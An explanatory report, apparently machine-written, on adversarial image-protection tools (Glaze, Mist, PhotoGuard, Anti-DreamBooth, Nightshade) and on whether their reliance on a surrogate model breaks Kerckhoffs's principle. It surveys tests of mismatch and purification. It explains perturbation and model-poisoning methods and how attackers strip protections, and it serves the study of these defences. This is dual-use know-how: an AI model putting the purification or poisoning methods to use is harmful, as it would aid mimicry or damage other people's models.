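# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Image Protections That Depend on the Surrogate Model

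## How a small change protects an image, and what the surrogate model is

Since early 2023, several research groups have published tools, such as Glaze, Mist, PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth, that make barely noticeable changes to a picture before its owner posts it, so that AI image models that later edit the picture or train on it produce poor results. Each tool computes these changes against one particular AI model, called the surrogate model, but whoever misuses the picture may run a different one. Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, says that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. A protection that fails once the opponent learns which surrogate the tool used would fall short of that rule. Failing because the opponent happens to use another model is a different problem, and telling the two apart requires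 some knowledge of what the changes do.

The first artwork released publicly under Glaze's protection was *Musa Victoriosa*, a painting by Karla Ortiz, the lead plaintiff in a class action against AI art companies. She was guarding against what had already happened to the American artist Hollie Mengert. A Reddit user trained a model to imitate Mengert's style and posted it for anyone to use. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, call this style mimicry and report that it takes only an open-source image model, as few as 20 of the artist's works, and about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In this report, the attacker is the person who does this, and the protector is the artist or the tool she uses. If the protection holds, an attacker who trains a model on the artist's altered pictures and then requests a picture in her style gets one in somebody else's style, or a garbled image.

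### Encoder, denoiser and fine-tuning

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures in many small steps, and the model learns to predict that noise. Repeatedly subtracting the predicted noise then turns pure noise into a new picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes a variant that needs less computation because it works on a compressed version of the picture, which drops detail people would not notice. Stable Diffusion, the open model family that most of the protection tools rely on, is of this type.

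Two parts of such a model matter for protection. The encoder, E, turns a picture x into a shorter list of numbers, z = E(x). The denoiser receives an encoding with noise mixed in and predicts the noise. (A decoder turns finished encodings back into pictures.) Training adjusts the denoiser's weights, θ, to make this error small:

L(z, θ) = average over t and n of ‖n − n_θ(z_t, t)‖²

Here n is the random noise, z_t is the encoding after t steps of noising, and n_θ is the denoiser's prediction.

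To edit a photo, an attacker starts the denoising from the encoding of that photo instead of from pure noise, and steers it with a text prompt. To copy a style or a face, an attacker must fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a handful of new pictures. In DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, the attacker pairs a few photos of a person with a phrase such as "a photo of sks person". Training lowers the denoiser's error on those photos until the meaningless word "sks" in a prompt produces that face. Style mimicry works the same way, with the artist's name in the captions. Most people use LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023) reports that LoRA's share on the open-source customisation platform is above 90%.

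### Finding the perturbation

Whether the attacker edits or fine-tunes, the picture passes through the encoder, so the encoder is an obvious place to interfere. The protector looks for a protective perturbation δ, one small number for every pixel value, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_decoy‖² over δ, with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and z_decoy is the encoding of some other picture. The image x + δ still looks like x to a viewer, but the rest of the model receives only the encoding, which resembles the decoy's. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PhotoGuard, calls this an encoder attack. The paper's decoy can be a plain grey image.

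The problem can't be solved in one step, so the tool uses projected gradient descent to approach a solution gradually. It encodes the current picture and measures the distance to the decoy. Then it computes the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would increase or decrease that distance. It moves every pixel one fixed step in the direction that reduces the distance, brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and repeats the process. Salman and colleagues ran 200 steps of 2/255 with ε set to 16/255, so no pixel value changed by more than 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

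A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take a picture of four pixels with brightness 100, 120, 140 and 160. Let the encoder reduce them to two numbers: the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, and the first plus the second minus the third minus the fourth. The picture encodes to (−40, −80). Any uniformly grey picture encodes to (0, 0), which can serve as the decoy. With a budget of 16 and steps of 8, the procedure runs like this:

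| | Pixels | Encoding | Distance to decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 120, 140, 160 | (−40, −80) | 89 |
| Step 1 | 108, 128, 132, 152 | (−40, −48) | 62 |
| Step 2 | 116, 136, 124, 144 | (−40, −16) | 43 |
| Step 3 | 116, 128, 132, 144 | (−24, −32) | 40 |

In the first two steps, the tool follows the gradient by raising the first two pixels and lowering the others. The third step would move the first pixel to 124 and the last to 136, each 24 levels from its starting value, so the tool pulls them back to 116 and 144. The middle pixels reverse direction in this step. Further steps gain almost nothing because the budget is used up.

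A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to more than changes to a few pixels could, if they all push in the same direction. The direction of the changes matters more than their size. Salman and colleagues compared edits of protected pictures with edits of the same pictures unprotected, and included random noise of equal strength as a control. On FID, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, the random noise scored 83 and the encoder attack 131. They reported that edits of the noisy pictures looked almost identical to edits of the originals.

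A denoiser attack interferes at the other point. It needs no decoy, and its formula is the training objective with the sign reversed:

maximise L(E(x + δ), θ) over δ, with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The steps are the same, except that the tool changes the pixels to raise the denoiser's error and draws fresh random noise each time, because the error is an average over many noise levels. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives this method from a different goal, which is to find the nearby picture to which the model assigns the lowest probability of being a real image. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so the paper substitutes the training error, which is an upper bound on the probability's negative logarithm. Raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity beneath it, so the case for the method rests more on experiments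 than on the derivation.

Fine-tuning reduces a model's error on its training pictures, so it is not obvious why a picture with a high error should spoil it. Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that, in reducing the error, the model learns the distortion that the perturbation introduced, which then appears in everything it generates. If so, perturbations that push all of an artist's pictures towards one common error should work better than perturbations that merely raise the error in whatever direction is easiest. They found that this was true when the common target was a busy, high-contrast pattern. Anti-DreamBooth had tried targets earlier and found almost no benefit, so much of the effect seems to depend on the choice of target.

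### What each tool does

Salman and colleagues built PhotoGuard to stop people from editing photos with AI, for instance to move two men from a tennis match to a wedding. They computed its perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Besides the encoder attack, PhotoGuard has an attack that needs more computation and targets the final output of the whole editing process. This second attack reached an FID of 168 and, unlike the encoder attack, also made the model ignore the attacker's text prompt. The full computation did not fit into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they computed gradients through only a few of the denoising steps.

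Glaze is an encoder attack against style mimicry, and the choice of decoy is its main idea. An image generator's encoder keeps objects, positions and colours along with style, and a perturbation that shifts all of these at once wastes its budget. Glaze therefore begins by running the artist's picture through a style-transfer model, which repaints it in another style T and leaves the subject alone. That repainted version, written Ω(x, T), is the decoy. Because the two pictures differ mostly in style, the budget goes into style. With Φ for the encoder, the tool solves:

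minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0) over δ

LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people, so the limit p caps the overall visible change rather than the change in any single pixel. α sets the penalty for exceeding that limit. To choose T, the tool ranks candidate styles by their distance from the artist's own work and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentile. In an example from the Glaze team, a model would take a realistic charcoal portrait for abstract art in the manner of Jackson Pollock.

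Shan and colleagues computed these perturbations mainly on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They set p at 0.05, a level at which more than 92% of 1,156 surveyed artists said they would post the altered work. When the attacker fine-tuned the same model that Glaze had used to compute the perturbations, artists judged the protection successful for about 94% of mimicry attempts on four living artists, compared with 5% without Glaze. The team says that Glaze gives little or no protection to styles that a base model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's.

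Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine an attack on the encoder with an attack on the denoiser. The perturbation, computed on Stable Diffusion with a budget of 17/255, is meant to protect paintings against both fine-tuning and editing. They combine the attacks because DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights, which can weaken an attack computed on the original weights, while most fine-tuning recipes leave the encoder unchanged. In their DreamBooth test, 88% of the generated images resembled the source paintings when those paintings were unprotected. The denoiser attack alone reduced this to 38%, the encoder attack alone to 26%, and the default mixture to 10%, though the result varied erratically with the weighting. Later papers classify Mist differently. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, list it with Glaze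 as an encoder attack, while *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as an attack on the denoising. Mist can run either attack alone or both together, so each description fits one of its settings.

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) is designed to stop people from generating fake pictures of a private person. It attacks the denoiser, by default that of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model it needs to disrupt does not exist yet when the protector publishes the photos, because the attacker will create it by training on them. The paper's best method therefore simulates the attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the generator on clean photos of the person, uses the copy to compute perturbations, fine-tunes the generator itself on the perturbed photos, and repeats. When the attacker used the same generator, face-detection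 software failed to find a face in 63% of the resulting images, up from 7% without protection.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the group that made Glaze, aims to damage the base model for all of its users, to deter companies from collecting pictures from the web without permission. The tool perturbs real photos of dogs, for example, until their encodings match those of AI-generated cats, while keeping the visible change within an LPIPS limit of 0.07. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when prompted for dogs. About 100 were enough to corrupt one concept. The surrogate is an open-source generator, and in the first round of tests the same model was both surrogate and target.

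### The adversary as the one seeking protection

All five tools borrow their method from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. In that research, the person adding the perturbation is normally the threat, and the model is what needs defending. For *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read the 88 broader-impact statements in adversarial machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2020, a leading conference. In 38 of them, attackers were bad and defenders good, and only 8 rejected that view. Protective perturbations reverse these roles, because the person perturbing the picture wants security and the model is used to cause harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes a research field around such uses.

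The terminology still comes from attacks on classifiers, where the person who alters the input is the attacker. The Nightshade paper therefore calls the artist the attacker. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) use the same terms in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a study of similar tools for portrait photos, and remark on the oddity that their "defender" is the party invading people's privacy. The switch in roles also changes who moves last. Someone who wants to fool a finished classifier can study it before crafting the input, but an artist has to alter the image first. As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress, once someone has downloaded a picture, nobody can change its perturbation, and the person who downloaded it is free to choose a model and a training method afterwards. Protectors therefore lack the advantage that the technique gives to whoever goes second.

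### Choosing the surrogate

Every formula above contains an encoder or a denoiser, and the protector must choose a specific one, called the surrogate model. The attacker's model is the target model. The case is matched if the two are the same and mismatched if they differ. In a mismatched case, protection depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on the surrogate still works on the target.

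The protector has few surrogate models to choose from, because the gradient steps run backwards through the model and so require its weights. In practice, protectors have used some version of Stable Diffusion. In 2023 this was also a fair guess at the attacker's model. Shan and colleagues began their Glaze tests by assuming that artist and attacker share an encoder, because the large majority of mimics used Stable Diffusion. Van Le and colleagues called knowing the attacker's generator the "convenient setting" and defended it as realistic because no other high-quality generator was open. For editing, at least, this guess is now less reliable. *MIRAGE* (2026) observes that most of the powerful image editors now run behind an interface that gives users no access to the weights.

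In the toy example, the finished perturbation was +16, +8, −8 and −16. These changes cancel, so an encoder that added up the four pixels would give the same output as before. Real encoders have more in common with each other than that, but how much more has to be found by experiment. The protector has to choose a surrogate when the picture goes online, before the attacker chooses the target model, and has no control over the attacker's choice. How well does the protection work when the two models differ?

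## What Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and what counts as obscurity

Experiments can measure how much protection survives on a different model, but they cannot settle whether a protector may reasonably count on the attacker not knowing which surrogate the tool used. That is a question about security through obscurity, which means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a system is designed. Cryptographers argued about it long before computers, and much of their argument goes back to an 1883 article in a French military journal.

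### The 1883 article and its successors

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use indefinitely. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third concerns the key, the secret value that correspondents use to encipher and decipher their messages. They must be able to communicate and remember it without written notes, and to change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs also wanted the cipher to be unbreakable in practice, to work over the telegraph, and to be portable and simple enough for one person to use without strain.

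Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, explains that the telegraph had changed the problem from protecting single messages to protecting a network with many users. The French army then used a codebook, a dictionary that replaced words and phrases with code groups. Everyone who sent or received messages needed a copy, and one stolen copy exposed everyone's messages. Kerckhoffs recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs objected to keeping the tables, dictionaries and machines that make up a system secret, and he expressly excluded the key from this objection.

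Some military authorities thought Kerckhoffs was asking too much. They said orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if its users can change the key at will. Kerckhoffs replied that a besieged commander's message to the relieving army stays sensitive for longer, and that whoever breaks one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. He agreed that armies must be able to change keys, but he doubted they would do so as often as they planned and thought it a mistake to count on it through a long campaign.

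Claude Shannon gave the principle a mathematical form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* describes a secrecy system as a set of transformations, one for each key, and assumes that the enemy "knows the system being used". The enemy has the whole set and knows how likely the sender is to pick each key, but does not know which key the sender picked. Shannon expected the objection that codebreakers often don't know what type of cipher they are facing. He answered that any system is eventually discovered, which makes the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", and that uncertainty about the type can count as part of the key. For example, a codebreaker who can't tell whether a message uses substitution (replacing letters), transposition (reordering them) or a Vigenère cipher (switching between several substitution alphabets) can treat the choice among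 the three as the first part of the unknown key.

By this count, uncertainty about the type adds little security. If the three types had equally many keys, hiding the type would triple the codebreaker's candidates, whereas adding one random letter to the key would multiply them by 26.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) extended Kerckhoffs's principle from ciphers to computers. One of its eight design principles, open design, is that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on potential attackers not knowing how it works.

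### Publication and secrets

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that everything else "should be considered public knowledge" (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Designers must assume that attackers know the design, but they do not have to publish it, although people sometimes cite Kerckhoffs as if he had told them to. A company can keep its cipher design secret and still comply, provided the cipher would remain secure if the design leaked. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, reads the principle in the same way, and adds that publication would have brought little benefit in 1883, when there was no large community of cryptographers to criticise a design.

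Kerckhoffs went further than the principle named after him. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and adopt one that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they wanted. He argued that officers who had never learned how codebreakers work made blunders that gave away the keys of even the best ciphers, and that nobody could teach them properly while the method was secret.

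Kerckhoffs objected to keeping the secret in a part of the system that many people hold and nobody can easily change. He did not object to secrets as such, since a cipher protects nothing if the interceptor knows everything the intended reader knows. Petitcolas reads the requirements about secrecy and keys together to mean that a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily, because every secret is a possible point of failure. Guillot says the secret should be whatever is easiest to change. Schneier considers an algorithm part of the key if it has to stay secret for the system to be safe, and says its designer should treat it that way.

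Schneier's remark suggests testing for obscurity by assuming the opponent has read all the design documents and checking which protections fail. Anything that had to stay out of those documents was serving as a key, and possibly a bad one. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out that people use the phrase loosely, sometimes for any hiding of a design and sometimes only for hiding as the main protection. Kerckhoffs's principle is aimed at the second kind of hiding. A system is secure through obscurity to the extent that its protection would disappear once the opponent learned the design, so a hidden design that would stay secure after disclosure is merely unpublished.

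### Four tests of a legitimate secret

None of these texts has a complete list of what makes a good secret, but together they supply four tests:

1. The secret comes from a set of possibilities too large to search.
2. It is separate from the design, so that the owner could disclose the design and keep the secret.
3. Ordinary use of the system does not reveal it.
4. The owner can replace it cheaply after a leak.

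The test of size comes from Shannon, who measured a cipher by its number of possible keys. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Trying them all at a billion per second would take some 13 billion years. The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out a second advantage of size in a 2008 comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. The owner of a randomly chosen key can calculate the odds that an opponent will guess it and decide whether to accept that risk, but nobody can calculate those odds for an algorithm.

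A huge number of keys is not enough, though. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of enciphered English leave only one plausible solution to a letter-replacement cipher, so in principle a codebreaker can recover the key from a single short message. Kerckhoffs had already shown how to start by noting that about one letter in five in French is an E. The most common symbol in a message therefore probably stands for E, and the rest follow by trial and error. Nobody could guess the key in advance, but every message enciphered with it reveals information about it, so the test about ordinary use has to be separate from the test of size.

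The tests about use and replacement appear in almost these words in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences of AI models. The guidelines let a defender keep a small amount of information secret if they can efficiently generate a new secret after a leak, and if an adversary who can query the system can't extract the current one. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of a classifier. If the classifier's scores for a picture are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the secret vector is 3, −1 and 5, the defended system returns 3.7, −0.8 and 5.1. An adversary who knows the expected scores can subtract them and recover the vector after one query. The defender may also use fresh randomness each time, as long as the adversary is assumed to know its distribution.

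The table applies the tests to four familiar secrets.

| Secret | Too many possibilities to search? | Separate from the design? | Safe in ordinary use? | Cheap to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key of a good modern cipher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the users can agree on a new one |
| Password | Only if it is long and random | Yes | Mostly, though a fake login page can capture it | Yes |
| Hidden door | No, a building has only so many walls | No, it is part of the building | No, a bystander can see someone use it | No, it takes a builder |
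| Unpublished algorithm | Nobody can tell | No, it is the design | Often not, if opponents can get a copy or study its output | No, every user needs a new system |

The password "password" is the right kind of secret but a poor choice, because it takes few guesses to find. Its owner can easily fix that by choosing a better one. The owner of the hidden door has no such remedy, but she can add a lock. The key is then a legitimate secret, and the hiding place is extra protection. Shannon left concealment, such as invisible ink, out of his theory because he considered it mainly a psychological problem. He did include an algorithm with no choice of key, as a limiting case. A system that applies the same transformation every time has exactly one key, chosen with certainty, so it offers no secrecy against an enemy who knows the system.

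Some secrets meet only some of the criteria on the list. In Schneier's example of a minefield, the exact position of the mines is part of the key and has to stay secret, but the method for choosing positions is less sensitive. There are so many possible layouts that the army could publish its method without revealing the one it used. But moving the mines is slow and dangerous, and every explosion reveals a position. Kerckhoffs discussed a similar case, the turning grille, a metal plate with holes through which the writer fills in a few letters of the message before turning the plate by a quarter and filling in the next few. He thought that an improved version was apparently unbreakable, but rejected it for use in war because it absolutely required secrecy. The older model that he illustrated had 36 squares and nine holes, which can be arranged in 4⁹, or 262,144, ways. That is a lot to check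 by hand but easy for a computer, so whether a set of possibilities is too large to search depends on the attacker's resources.

### Reasons for assuming that the opponent knows

The assumption is often false on any given day, as Shannon admitted, so it needs a defence. Kerckhoffs argued that even if no clerk takes bribes, a secret system held by many officers is at risk in every engagement that any of them takes part in. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise say that it is unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed computer system secret. The argument weakens when fewer people hold the secret, and Kerckhoffs granted that many ingenious arrangements would serve a few people exchanging letters for a short time.

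Another argument is that outsiders find flaws that the designers missed. Kerckhoffs told a story about a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to read it without the key, and the officer managed it within hours. The ministry had been trusting a cipher that it had evidently never tried to break. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002), an internet standards draft that expired without adoption, argues that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. Its example is a weakness in the domain name system, which translates domain names into network addresses. Attackers knew about the weakness long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush think that withholding it probably delayed the cryptographic fix.

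Schneier wrote that every cryptographic system he could think of that was developed in secret turned out to have flaws when it became public, including two connected with the US National Security Agency. But he also says that almost all cryptographic systems are insecure, so most designs that were public from the start would have flaws too. His better evidence is that almost all the secure systems grew out of published designs. Simson Garfinkel, co-author of a well-known handbook on Unix security, added in a comment on the CERIAS post that open code is safer only if people audit it, find the flaws and get them fixed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) concedes that the usual reasons for rejecting obscurity are claims about economics and human behaviour more than about computer science, and that they would be more convincing outside the field with firmer theory or data.

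Hall and colleagues describe a case where open attacks clearly did change practice. Around 2000, companies and governments believed they could safely publish a dataset once they had removed the names. Researchers identified individuals in published data from AOL and Netflix, among others, and organisations became much less willing to publish such data. If the companies had kept their methods secret, the weakness would have remained, and fewer people would have known about it.

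The last reason, which relies least on anecdotes, is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked algorithm. Users can choose a new key, but somebody has to design a new algorithm and get it to every user. The CERIAS post, by a co-author of the same handbook, calls a system that depends on a secret algorithm brittle, because once an opponent has the algorithm, little or no protection remains and nobody can repair it. An opponent who learns the algorithm and keeps quiet can exploit it for a long time. Schneier adds that even without a leak, two groups that want to keep their messages from each other need separate algorithms if the algorithm is the secret, when they could otherwise share one and use different keys.

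### Obscurity as an extra layer

The CERIAS post argues that people now take the slogan "no security through obscurity" too far, and its writer accepts blame for helping to spread it in the early 1990s. Hiding a design can make attacks more laborious and easier to notice, because attackers have to probe the system to learn how it works, and probing can set off an alarm. The post also claims that most existing systems already depend on obscurity, since they contain flaws that no attacker has found yet. It does not recommend secrecy as the primary protection. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recorded the same objection in a footnote, attributing it especially to people with a military background. On this view, the mechanism must not depend on attackers' ignorance, but a secret design may significantly increase the difficulty of breaking in and, above all, the risk of being caught.

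Recent experiments support the dissenters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studies attackers who can't inspect the image classifier they want to fool, so they craft altered pictures on a substitute model and rely on the pictures fooling the target too. Large tests on two standard image collections, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, showed that attackers can do better when the substitute matches the target in whether it has been hardened against altered pictures. An owner who reveals only that a model is hardened, and not how, can therefore make it easier to attack.

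Obscurity provides a real but limited gain here. The hidden fact has two possible values, so an opponent guessing blindly is right half the time, and one who can try both versions need not guess. Judged by its number of possible values, it is about as weak as a secret can be. The study treats obscurity as an addition to other defences and recommends that owners diversify those defences.

Hall and colleagues grant the dissenters that an attack may well be harder if a designer builds in the best available protections and then keeps the design secret. The dispute is over whether that benefit is worth losing outside reviewers, and Schneier's answer depends on the case. He thinks a design is worth publishing when a community exists that can judge it and others on the same side can learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions, but missile guidance does not, and he would keep it classified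 because few friendly readers could use the details while hostile ones could. Neither he nor the CERIAS post defends a system whose security would collapse if its design became public.

### The principle in research on adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples adopted the principle after many papers proposed ways to make classifiers robust against altered inputs and other researchers soon showed that most of these defences did not work. Carlini and colleagues put much of the blame on weak testing. Citing Kerckhoffs, they tell designers to assume that an adversary knows exactly how the defence works. They call it unreasonable to expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even from an adversary who can't see the model itself.

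Gradient masking shows why a defence should be tested against an adversary who knows how it works. The usual way to fool a classifier is to follow its gradient, as the protection tools do when they compute a perturbation. Some defences distort the gradient so that following it no longer leads to an input that fools the classifier. The standard attack then fails and the defence scores very well, although such inputs still exist. An adversary who knows about the distortion can find them another way, for instance by querying the model or optimising a different objective, so the defence works only against attackers who do not know about it.

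This is why the emphasis falls on the adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it and staying within the limits set by the defender's stated assumptions. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying only adversaries who are unaware of the defence, and call success against them a bare minimum. Carlini and a co-author had tested against such adversaries in an earlier paper, to show that some defences failed even then. Both now regret not making that purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to support such tests.

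The habit of testing defences against adaptive attacks took time to spread. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable despite its original evaluation, then developed attacks to exploit them. They said that they were criticising the evaluations and that the underlying techniques might still have some merit.

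Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence which withstands a fully informed adversary also withstands one who knows less. They are writing about defenders who own the model, so every adversary faces the same one. This step does not carry over to artists protecting their pictures, because each adversary uses his own model. An adversary who has never heard of Glaze may get past it only because his image generator happens to have a different encoder.

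## Mismatch: who does not know what, and whether protection survives another model

An attacker can get past Glaze without learning anything about it if his generator happens to use a different encoder from the one Glaze was optimized against. In this case the protector lacked information, because they had to guess which model the attacker would use. Security through obscurity concerns what the attacker does not know, so this kind of failure needs a separate explanation.

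### Two kinds of ignorance

The attacker may not know which algorithm altered a picture or which surrogate model it used, and this is a matter of secrecy. The protector does not know the target model. This is a matter of coverage, because a perturbation disrupts some models and not others, and she cannot tell in advance whether it will disrupt the attacker's. Publishing the surrogate's name does not change coverage, because a perturbation already in a picture affects every model exactly as it did before.

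In the four-pixel example, the perturbation disrupts the subtracting encoder, which served as the surrogate, but has no effect on an encoder that adds up the pixels. If two attackers both use the adding encoder, both get a clean encoding, even if only one has read the tool's source code. If both use the subtracting encoder, both get a spoiled one. Reading the source code makes a difference only if the attacker acts on it, most obviously by switching to the adding encoder.

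An attacker who learns the surrogate therefore gains mainly a reason to choose a different model. This is worth something to him if he would otherwise have used the surrogate or a close relative, and if he has a good alternative. It is worth nothing if he was going to use an unrelated model anyway. (Knowing the algorithm can also help him build a program that removes its perturbations, but that attack does not depend on mismatch.)

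Mismatch protects the sender in cryptography, but it can help an attacker defeat an image protection. A codebreaker who applies the wrong cipher to a message gets nonsense, whereas an attacker who uses a model other than the surrogate on a protected picture may get what he wanted. Keeping the surrogate secret can stop him from deliberately avoiding it, but he may still happen to use a different model.

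### Five levels of attacker knowledge

Tests of protections are hard to compare unless researchers state how much the attacker knows. Attacker knowledge can be divided into five levels, and the differences between them matter in practice.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaware | Nothing about any protection | He can defeat it only by accident, for instance with an editor unlike the surrogate |
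| 2. Aware | That someone applied some protection | He can clean the picture by general means or try several models |
| 3. Querying | He can also run the tool on pictures of his choice | He can compare pictures before and after protection |
| 4. Informed | The algorithm and the surrogate model | He can compute the same kind of perturbation himself, and he knows which model to avoid |
| 5. Fully informed | Also the random choices the tool made for this image | He can test a guess at the original by protecting it with the same choices and comparing the result with the published picture |

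The random choices include the style that Glaze picks as a decoy and the noise that a denoiser attack draws at each step. An attacker can easily reach the lower levels. Shan and colleagues released Glaze as a free application for Mac and Windows in March 2023, which gave query access to anyone with a computer. Most academic tools come with a paper that describes the algorithm and names the surrogate, and often with the code, so a reader of the paper is already informed.

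Van Le and colleagues graded their 2023 tests of Anti-DreamBooth on a different scale, based mainly on what the protector knows about the attacker. In the convenient setting, she knows which generator he will fine-tune, which special word he will use for the person ("sks" by default) and which prompt he will train with. In the adverse settings, she lacks at least one of these facts. In the uncontrolled setting, some unprotected photos have leaked, and the attacker mixes them with the protected ones. None of these settings specifies whether he knows that photos have been protected.

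In the adverse settings, protection depended on more than the model. When the attacker replaced "sks" with another made-up word, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 34%, although the faces that did appear still looked little like the person. In the uncontrolled setting, the share fell to 29% when two of the four training photos were clean and to 8% when three were, compared with 7% with no protection.

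"White-box" usually means full access to a system, but papers on image protection differ on who has that access. Van Le and colleagues call the convenient setting "white-box" because the protector has full knowledge of the attacker's setup. Shan and colleagues use the term for a mimic who has Glaze's algorithm and feature extractor, which is level 4 in the table. A claim that a protection holds in a white-box test can therefore mean that the protector guessed everything correctly, or that the attacker knew everything relevant. The most common test in these papers, a matched test against an unaware attacker, is the easiest case for the protector on both scales.

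### A test with 2,100 edits

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who switches editors and one who first purifies the picture, processing it to remove the perturbation. The attacker is at most aware of the protection and has no access to its algorithm, gradients or outputs when he builds his purifier. The paper adds that an ordinary user with no malicious intent can undo a protection without noticing if his editor differs from the surrogate.

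The test set has 42 pictures: 32 celebrity portraits, five objects and five animals. Zhao and colleagues combined each picture with ten written editing instructions and five masks, which mark the area to redraw. This gives 2,100 editing tasks, but because they reuse the same 42 pictures, they provide less independent evidence than 2,100 tasks on different pictures would.

They protected every picture with six methods, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate. The methods include PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM, the denoiser attack that Liang, Wu and colleagues derived. SDS uses an approximation of the gradient that takes less compute. DiffusionGuard targets the early denoising steps and varies the mask while it computes the perturbation, and AdvPaint is designed for inpainting. The target models were the surrogate itself and the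 inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.0.

For each task, the researchers edited the protected picture and the clean original with the same instruction, then measured how much the two results differed. One measure was PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the root-mean-square difference between corresponding pixel values. At 20 decibels (dB), e is 25.5 levels out of 255, and every further 6 dB halves it. In this test a high PSNR is bad for the protector, because it means the attacker got nearly the same edit as he would have from an unprotected picture. Even a harmless change lowers the score. Editing unprotected pictures after ordinary JPEG compression gave 22.2 dB, a difference of about 20 levels.

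The other main measure was FID, which Salman and colleagues also used to test PhotoGuard. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of pictures are in the average and spread of those lists. It is zero for identical sets. A low PSNR means individual edits came out differently, and a high FID means the edits as a group look different from normal ones.

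The table gives PSNR in dB. EditorClean is the stronger of the two purifiers that Zhao and colleagues built. The last row gives the results for clean pictures processed by EditorClean, which are the fairest reference for the purified columns because the purifier alters every picture a little.

| Protection | Edited on SD 1.5 (surrogate) | Edited on SD 2.0 | Purified, then SD 1.5 | Purified, then SD 2.0 |
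|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 18.53 | 18.31 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.87 | 19.35 | 18.97 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 19.32 | 19.12 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.18 | 17.87 | 17.52 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.20 | 17.52 | 17.16 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 15.66 | 19.14 | 18.88 |
| None | | | 19.58 | 19.28 |

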